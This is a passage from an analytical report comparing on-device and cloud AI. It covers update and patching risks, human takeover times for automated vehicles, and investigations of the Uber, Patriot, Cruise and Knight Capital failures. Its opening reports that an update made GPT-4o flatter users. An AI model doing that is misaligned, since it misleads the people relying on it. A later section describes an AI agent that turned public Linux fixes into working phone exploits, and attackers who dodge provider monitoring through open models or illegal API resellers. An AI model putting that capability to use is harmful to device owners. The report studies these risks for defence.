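In April 2025, OpenAI had to fix GPT-4o after an update caused it to flatter users. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Its standard tests did not measure flattery, so the results looked good.

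OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and brought back the old version about five days later. It took OpenAI roughly three of those days to find out that it had a problem. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the old version was back for all free users and should reach paying users later that day.

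Restoring the old version removed the fault but did not correct the training that caused it, and Altman wrote that OpenAI was still working on further fixes to the model's personality. OpenAI could monitor how people were using the new model, while the maker of an offline device may learn of bad behaviour only from complaints. The fix may also require a large download. New instructions are a short text that a device can download quickly, but replacing a model like the one in Chrome means sending about 4 GB to every computer.

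The owner of a local model gains stability in return, because nobody can change the model's behaviour overnight, for better or worse. A hospital can keep using the exact version it tested, whereas ChatGPT's users got the flattering model without asking for it.

### A fast update that stopped millions of computers

Quick central updates can do great damage even on machines the customer owns. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of threat-detection settings to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. As in Cloudflare's outage, quick delivery spread the bad file widely, though no AI model was at fault.

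CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. In the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cameras that check in every 14 days on average, only about 370 would have downloaded it in that time. If the cameras checked in every half hour, about 88,000 would have downloaded it.

The repair depended much more on where the software ran. ChatGPT's users got the old model back without doing anything. Many of the crashed Windows computers couldn't stay running long enough to download the corrected file, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. That is tedious in an office and much harder for cameras on motorway gantries or sensors on a pipeline. A device avoids most of this trouble if it keeps a working copy of its old software and returns to it after a failed start.

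CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such files in stages. This slows updates, but a delay of a few hours is small compared with the 181 days that fixes took to reach Pixel phones. Makers can probably remove most of the patching delay without sending every update to every device at once.

### How soon an attacker can be ready

Late patches matter more if attackers work quickly. *Aftershock* gave an AI agent only public Linux fixes and asked it to build attacks on Android phones that had not yet received them. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model available to any paying customer, and had no general web access, so it couldn't copy published attacks.

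The researchers filtered more than 10,000 published flaws and tried 152. The agent triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app and turned 17 into working attacks. A separate program confirmed each attack by checking that the app could take control of a fresh virtual phone and read a secret file. The median attack took 14.3 hours of the agent's time and cost $321. Including failed attempts, the cost was about $1,700 per working attack. The agent then adapted nine of the attacks to real Pixel phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

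If an attacker starts work when a fix comes out and finishes 14.3 hours later, even a fleet that checks in daily would still be 57% unpatched. A fleet that checks in every 14 days would be 96% unpatched.

These attacks start from an app on the phone, so the attacker must still persuade the owner to install it. The 14.3 hours also measure only how long it takes to build an attack, not how long criminals wait before using one. However, someone published a detailed account of an Android exploit for one of the flaws 62 days before Google shipped the fix to Pixels.

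*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 3 November that companies were fixing flaws in record numbers, with more than a thousand in Linux alone in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting these flaws.

Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The two statements are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI against old weaknesses that organisations never repaired. In that case, devices that never update would be the most attractive targets.

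The NCSC linked the lower costs to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers who run an open model avoid provider-side monitoring altogether. Those who go through a reseller use a provider's cloud model, and monitoring has evidently not stopped all of them. The agency didn't say what share of attacks used each route, so its report can't be used to determine how much protection monitoring provides.

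NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was published on 1 December, after two AI models had beaten the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. The owner of an open Ollama server can do both in an afternoon. A Pixel owner can avoid unfamiliar apps but has to wait for Google to release fixes.

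## Experiments on how quickly people can take control

Drivers in experiments take just under three seconds, on average, to take over from an automated car, but they may need ten seconds or more to understand the traffic around them. A remote supervisor also has to wait for pictures and commands to cross a network. These times matter for the Cyber Centre's fourth claim, that a machine may act too quickly for a person to step in, because a supervisor can prevent a harm only by responding before it happens.

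The response has five parts: the supervisor notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do and sends a command, and then the machine reacts. Most of the studies are about cars, and they usually measure the first three parts together, as the time from a warning or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

### Taking over from an automated car

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, each for one set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

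The standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but it measures how much the averages differed between conditions, so a designer can't use it to work out how many individual drivers are slow. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that individual times are usually skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average.

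Drivers who took a long time to take over may have been able to do it faster. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people take longer when they have more time. The table shows other effects that Zhang and colleagues found by comparing conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
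| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert and having no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A warning, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the warning | 0.54 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, type of warning and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device seems largely physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the warning.

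Takeovers in real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers in which drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds. They were probably test drivers who were already watching the road.

Some cars give much less warning than drivers need. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that one car gave drivers an average of 0.56 seconds to take over before it left its lane, and another gave 0.47 seconds. Even the shortest of the 520 average takeover times was longer than either. The paper calls 2.72 seconds the minimum for a safe takeover, but that figure is an average, so many drivers would need longer.

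### From touching the wheel to being in control

Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they know how to respond. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator experiment in which drivers looked up 0.5 seconds after the warning, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirror after about 3 seconds.

To measure understanding, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated videos of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. They got better at placing the cars as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver doesn't need to remember the position of six cars to brake safely, so these times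 are probably longer than many emergencies require.

But Lu and colleagues cite other simulator experiments with similar results. In one, only a few participants got through a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, but many more did with 5 or 8 seconds. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. Steering and speed may take 20 to 40 seconds to settle completely.

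*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best road evidence on what happens after a takeover. Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising systems that steer and control speed. They excluded cases where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and analysed the remaining 6,206.

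In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

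This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + sb/c²

If neither car brakes, the time to collision falls by one second every second. For a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it starts at 4 seconds and keeps falling until the braking rate b exceeds 10²/40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. The gap keeps shrinking while the driver presses the pedal and the brakes build up force. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these approaches had not eased after five seconds.

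A very quick reaction can be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues note that in several studies, drivers who had little time reacted quickly but braked or steered severely.

### Attention during long periods of watching

There is much less evidence on how takeover times change after hours of uneventful monitoring. Liang and colleagues explain that monotony can cause fatigue even in people who aren't sleepy, leaving them less able to regain awareness of what is happening. Zhang and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of drowsiness or of time spent in automated driving, because the studies they reviewed often reported neither. Closing one's eyes for an experiment adds 1.19 seconds to takeover time, but a driver who has fallen asleep could take far longer or not respond at all.

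Better alerts may help people take control faster. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants who monitored self-driving ground and aerial vehicles reported better awareness, and no increase in workload, with touch alerts than with visual alerts alone. These ratings don't measure how quickly participants acted.

Companies can also avoid asking people to watch continuously. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told US Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts and give advice when a truck requests it. In a letter published with Aurora's, the robotaxi company Waymo says that its agents don't passively monitor vehicles either. The agents don't have to stay alert for an emergency, but they also won't step in if a vehicle fails to detect that it needs help.

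### Driving over a network

A remote driver faces two network delays, one before the picture arrives and one before the command reaches the vehicle. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured both over a 4G network while people drove a small test vehicle. Signals took about 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, and commands took about 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in the combined 0.4 seconds.

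The average delay can hide short interruptions. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) cites earlier research in which congestion and sudden increases in delay led to unstable steering, late braking and disoriented operators. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving vehicle companies, states that May Mobility's one-way delay is normally 0.10 to 0.14 seconds but can reach 0.5 seconds. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous.

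*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) classified 183 occasions on the streets of Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. A driverless service wouldn't have a safety driver as a backup.

Most of the companies in the Senate office's report don't let remote staff drive. Their staff suggest a route or approve a plan, and the vehicle decides whether to follow it. The report criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. Waymo (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 0.15 seconds from its US centres and 0.25 seconds from those abroad. That difference is small compared with the "matter of seconds" that Waymo says its vehicles wait for advice on average. Advice from either location would come too late to prevent most collisions,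 and Waymo says it isn't meant to prevent them.

### One supervisor and many machines

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a simulation in which 24 people each watched video from three, five, seven and nine self-driving vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They had to spot stuck vehicles and assign them to another operator. Coventry University, where the researchers work, says the study found that one person could supervise five vehicles without being overwhelmed.

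The participants relied heavily on what the vehicles reported. When a vehicle requested help, they intervened 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94% of the time. Normally, the border of a vehicle's video turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. When the researchers withheld this signal, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell think the signal reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. A supervisor who relies on a vehicle's reports may be of little use when the vehicle's assessment of its own condition is wrong.

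Other estimates of how many machines one person can handle are far higher. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports research involving Oregon State University in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. These are different jobs, and an agent who answers occasional requests can serve many more vehicles than one who has to watch them all. A manageable workload also doesn't guarantee a quick response to any particular machine.

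The more vehicles a person supervises, the longer each may have to wait for help. In the Coventry simulation, each vehicle met a situation designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes. If a supervisor spent 20 seconds on each situation, five vehicles would keep that person busy 17% of the time, nine vehicles 30%, and thirty vehicles all of the time. A vehicle that needed help while the supervisor was busy would have to wait, which would add to the response time.

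### The chance of acting in time

Suppose a supervisor is watching one car over the 4G link and sees it heading for an obstacle. The network takes 0.4 seconds in total. Going by Wang and Zhou's road data, the danger takes perhaps another 1.2 seconds to start easing after the supervisor brakes. With t seconds available, the supervisor has t − 1.6 seconds to notice, understand and decide.

For the supervisor's own reaction, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* provides a mean of 3.12 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.62, from 30 people in a driving simulator. The example assumes that these times follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few people take much longer than most. For a mean m and standard deviation d, its two parameters are

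σ² = ln(1 + d²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

Here σ is 0.197 and μ is 1.118. The probability of acting in time is

P(t) = Φ((ln(t − 1.6) − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With 3 seconds available, the supervisor has 1.4 seconds to react, z is −3.97, and the probability is about 0.004%. With 10 seconds, z is 5.13 and success is almost certain. With 1 second, the delays alone take too long.

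The table adds two less certain cases. The second row uses the mean and standard deviation from the 129 studies to roughly represent people whose times vary more. The third row describes an invented supervisor who has been looking at another vehicle and needs 8 seconds on average to take control, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds.

| Supervisor | 1 second available | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
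|---|---|---|---|
| Ready and watching (mean 3.12 s) | 0% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
| More variable (mean 2.72 s) | 0% | 14% | 99% |
| Looking elsewhere (mean 8 s) | 0% | Under 0.1% | 63% |

The 3-second results depend a good deal on the assumptions. If the car responded instantly, the first supervisor's chance of success would rise to about 20%. The 10-second results assume that everyone responds eventually. If supervisors missed 8% of emergencies, as the Coventry participants missed 8% of requests for help, the first supervisor would succeed about 92% of the time.

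The 0.4-second network delay occurs because the supervisor is outside the car, whether the car's model runs on board or in a data centre. A supervisor sitting in the car would avoid this delay.

### Expected emergencies and real ones

Participants in these experiments know that something is likely to happen. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list this among the limits of the research and point out that collisions come from unusually slow responses, which averages conceal. The 129 studies also excluded drivers who never reacted from their averages. On the other hand, some participants may take less care to respond quickly than they would on a road, because a simulator can't hurt anyone. On balance, drivers probably need longer than 2.72 seconds to take control in an unexpected first emergency, but these studies can't show how much longer.

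Problems also occur far more often in experiments than they normally would in a supervisor's work. Coventry participants supervising nine vehicles faced a situation designed to make them intervene about every 67 seconds. Requests for help may be fairly common in practice. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* reports that Cruise, a robotaxi company, confirmed that its cars needed human assistance every 4 to 5 miles, or every 16 to 20 minutes at an average of 15 mph. But dangerous mistakes that a car's system fails to detect are presumably much rarer, and a supervisor might work for months without seeing one.

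Designers can change the available time more than they can change human reactions. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff may drive a robotaxi only as a last resort, and never above 10 mph. In the earlier example of a car 28 metres from a pedestrian, none of the three supervisors in the table would have a realistic chance of succeeding at 50 km/h. At 10 mph, the car takes 6.3 seconds to cover the same distance, and under the same assumptions the ready supervisor succeeds about 98% of the time, but the one who was looking elsewhere succeeds only about 18% of the time.

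An automatic stop doesn't require a quick human response. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Motional, which also answered the senator, says its vehicles move to a safe position and stop if they lose the connection while a remote agent is helping. Both measures depend on the vehicle detecting a problem. If its cameras have missed a pedestrian, nothing prompts it to ask for help or stop, and a supervisor who is waiting for requests won't know that anything is wrong.

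## Accident investigations and crash statistics

Unlike takeover experiments, accident investigations show what people and machines did when nobody expected trouble. Some are detailed enough to check whether it mattered if the model ran on the device or in the cloud.

Several accidents have involved machines that computed their decisions locally. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. By contrast, the faulty orders that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 came from central servers.

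| Case | Where the machine computed the decision | Time available | Could anyone have stopped it? | Would the cloud have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | In the car | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | Yes, the operator, if she had been watching | Probably not |
| Patriot shootings | At the missile battery | About a minute for the Tornado | Yes, the crew by waiting, and for the F-18 the officer who readied the launchers | Not by itself, though a better link to headquarters might have |
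| Cruise, the collision | In the car | 0.78 seconds after the woman entered its lane | No person, but the car could have braked in time | It would have made braking in time harder |
| Cruise, the dragging | In the car | 0.05 seconds before it moved off, then 7 seconds of dragging | Remote staff, if the car had waited for them | No, but a rule requiring approval would have |
| Knight Capital | On eight central servers | 45 minutes, after an hour and a half of unread warnings | Yes | The servers were already central |

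### Tempe, second by second

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with the company's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman pushing a bicycle began crossing a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, describes what the system computed as the car approached.

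| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
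| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around her, so a one-second block on braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The block ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, about 350 feet away. But whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last moments it did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

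Uber had built in the one-second block because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation shows how much the pause cost. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. If braking builds up at a steady rate j from a speed v, then after t seconds

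speed = v − jt²/2 and distance = vt − jt³/6

With j = 5, the car covers the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds and hits her at about 35 mph, so removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly from the actual 39 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20, which by the same reasoning would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. If the brakes had instantly delivered the full force that the road surface allowed, the car could just have stopped in time. The failure to predict her path did the most harm, followed by the limits on braking and then the pause.

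The operator could have prevented the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which is roughly how long drivers take in experiments. This estimate probably understates the time available. It seems to be based on full braking starting 2 seconds before the impact, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. But the car would have travelled only about 21 metres while stopping, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds without braking, so the operator could have braked nearly a second later and still avoided the crash.

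Her inattention was partly predictable. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

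The software would have made the same errors in a data centre. When Uber ran a later version in a simulation of the crash, it classified the woman correctly and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. A connection could have let a supervisor watch the operator in real time. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when an operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alert the operator immediately and send a report to a supervisor. Sending the report requires a connection, but the driving model can stay in the car.

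### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. In 2003 its computer classified objects in the sky by comparing their flight with programmed criteria. That counts as edge AI under the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's broad definition, which includes hand-written rules.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

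So a person did decide to shoot, and had far longer to decide than any driver in Tempe or San Francisco. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The classification criteria were also too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat in Iraq.

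The battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry believed that the poor connection may have made these codes harder to get, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, but listed it as one of eight contributing factors.

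After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to give themselves more time by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could still track targets automatically, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on the alertness of Patriot crews after the shootings, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on the F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

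An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, and that he either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A human approval step is of limited use if the approver doesn't know what the approval will trigger.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The two rates differ so much because there were only nine enemy ballistic missiles to shoot at, and when nearly everything in the sky is friendly,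 even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the shots.

A data centre applying the same broad criteria would have classified the Tornado the same way. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Sharing data between batteries, aircraft and ships would reduce that isolation without moving the model to a data centre. A battery that depended on a distant server for its classifications could not have defended anyone while its communications equipment was in transit.

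### The Cruise robotaxi that moved off again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with no driver or passengers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

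The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. She was then about 21.5 feet away, and the car was traveling at 18.4 mph. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have prevented the impact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. When Cruise announced the findings, it nevertheless said that its car "unavoidably struck her". The car's camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan's impact, the paths the Cruise car predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility.

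No remote supervisor could have responded in 0.78 seconds, and a cloud model might have been too slow as well. If the car could brake as hard as the one in Tempe, it needed about 12 feet to stop. That leaves roughly 9 feet, or a third of a second, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take full effect. The two-way delay measured in the test of remote driving over 4G was longer than that, at 0.4 seconds. Cruise avoided this delay by running the model in the car, but the software still reacted too late.

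The dragging had a different cause. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started pulling over to the side of the road to reduce danger to other traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own location. Without these three errors, it would have made an emergency stop. It halted 8.8 seconds after the impact because its wheels were slipping, still without having detected a person underneath. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

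Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, received a short video of the collision within seconds. They had live pictures and sound within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. That left them less than 4 seconds to understand the situation and get a command to the car. They saw the woman on the bonnet and heard bumps, so they understood that something terrible had happened, but the car pulled over without waiting for them. Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should at least have needed their approval before moving again.

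Waiting would have done little harm, because the car was already stationary. Pulling over may be sensible after a minor bump on a busy road, but a car can't choose correctly between stopping and pulling over if its software has misinterpreted the collision. Software running in a data centre could have made the same mistake with the same sensor readings.

Information from the remote staff also spread slowly within Cruise. Its crisis team in San Francisco had to work out for itself, early the next morning, that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

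The commissioned reports have limits as evidence. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors. Both reports also excluded safety engineering, so the engineering lessons are largely Koopman's own. The reports are probably reliable on the timing of the crash, since several of their findings embarrass the company that paid for them.

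### Knight Capital's eight servers

Knight Capital's order router was a program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July 2012, the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains why this mistake was so costly.

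The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

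From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading started, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in an account with a nominal limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, although one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically at a set loss.

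If the loss grew evenly, it came to about $10 million a minute, and an automatic stop after one minute would have prevented almost all of it. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Central control gave Knight many of the advantages people expect from the cloud. It owned all the machines, they were connected, and its staff could in principle have turned them off. But an eighth of this very small fleet had missed an update, and the staff took 45 minutes to stop the damage. In a system that acts this fast, an automatic limit improves safety more than the choice between edge and central servers.

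### Harm that fast machines prevent

Accidents like these can show how a failure happened and which safeguards were missing, but not how often machines that act locally cause harm, because investigators do not study the cases where a car brakes in time. A fair comparison also needs evidence of the harm that fast local decisions prevent.

Investigators of the Tempe crash found that the Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which ran in the car and worked independently of Uber's system. Uber had disabled it during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

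Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before, about half the average time a driver takes to respond. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car didn't need to stop completely because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

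Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling at or slightly above that for most of its approach. But the NTSB also describes a physical test in which the British organisation Thatcham Research drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In European safety tests, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. These tests are good evidence that local braking could have saved the woman's life. They don't measure how many crashes such systems prevent in ordinary traffic, where sensors get dirty and drivers may pay less attention because they trust the car.

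The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged, and certainly or probably destroyed, all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too brief for a person to control directly. After a Patriot battery shot down the F-18, the US Air Force required batteries to get its approval before firing. This prevented further mistakes, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get approval when one is on its way.

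### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose cars are driven by onboard computers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference over such a long distance. But Waymo chose which human drivers to count as comparable, and the result depends on how closely their roads, times of day and weather match those of its own cars, and on how many minor injuries those drivers never reported. Errors in the comparison could change the figure a good deal, but they would have to be very large to remove the whole advantage.

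The figure measures the complete service, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of computing in the car. Waymo's driving software also can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and the cars operate only in areas the company has chosen. A car that sent every decision to a data centre might keep much of the safety benefit, as long as its connection never failed. Still, the record shows that machines acting without a person's approval can be much safer than people doing the same job, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that fast autonomous action increases danger.

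Crash statistics provide less evidence about rare disasters. Suppose human drivers would have killed one person per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average. Over 270 million miles, they would have killed 2.7 people on average, and an equally dangerous fleet of self-driving cars would have about a 7% chance (e^(−2.7)) of killing nobody. So even a record of no deaths over this distance would be only moderate evidence that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

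An average over all trips can also hide a problem in one kind of place. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Vehicles had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. If so, a count of injury crashes would include none of these incidents.

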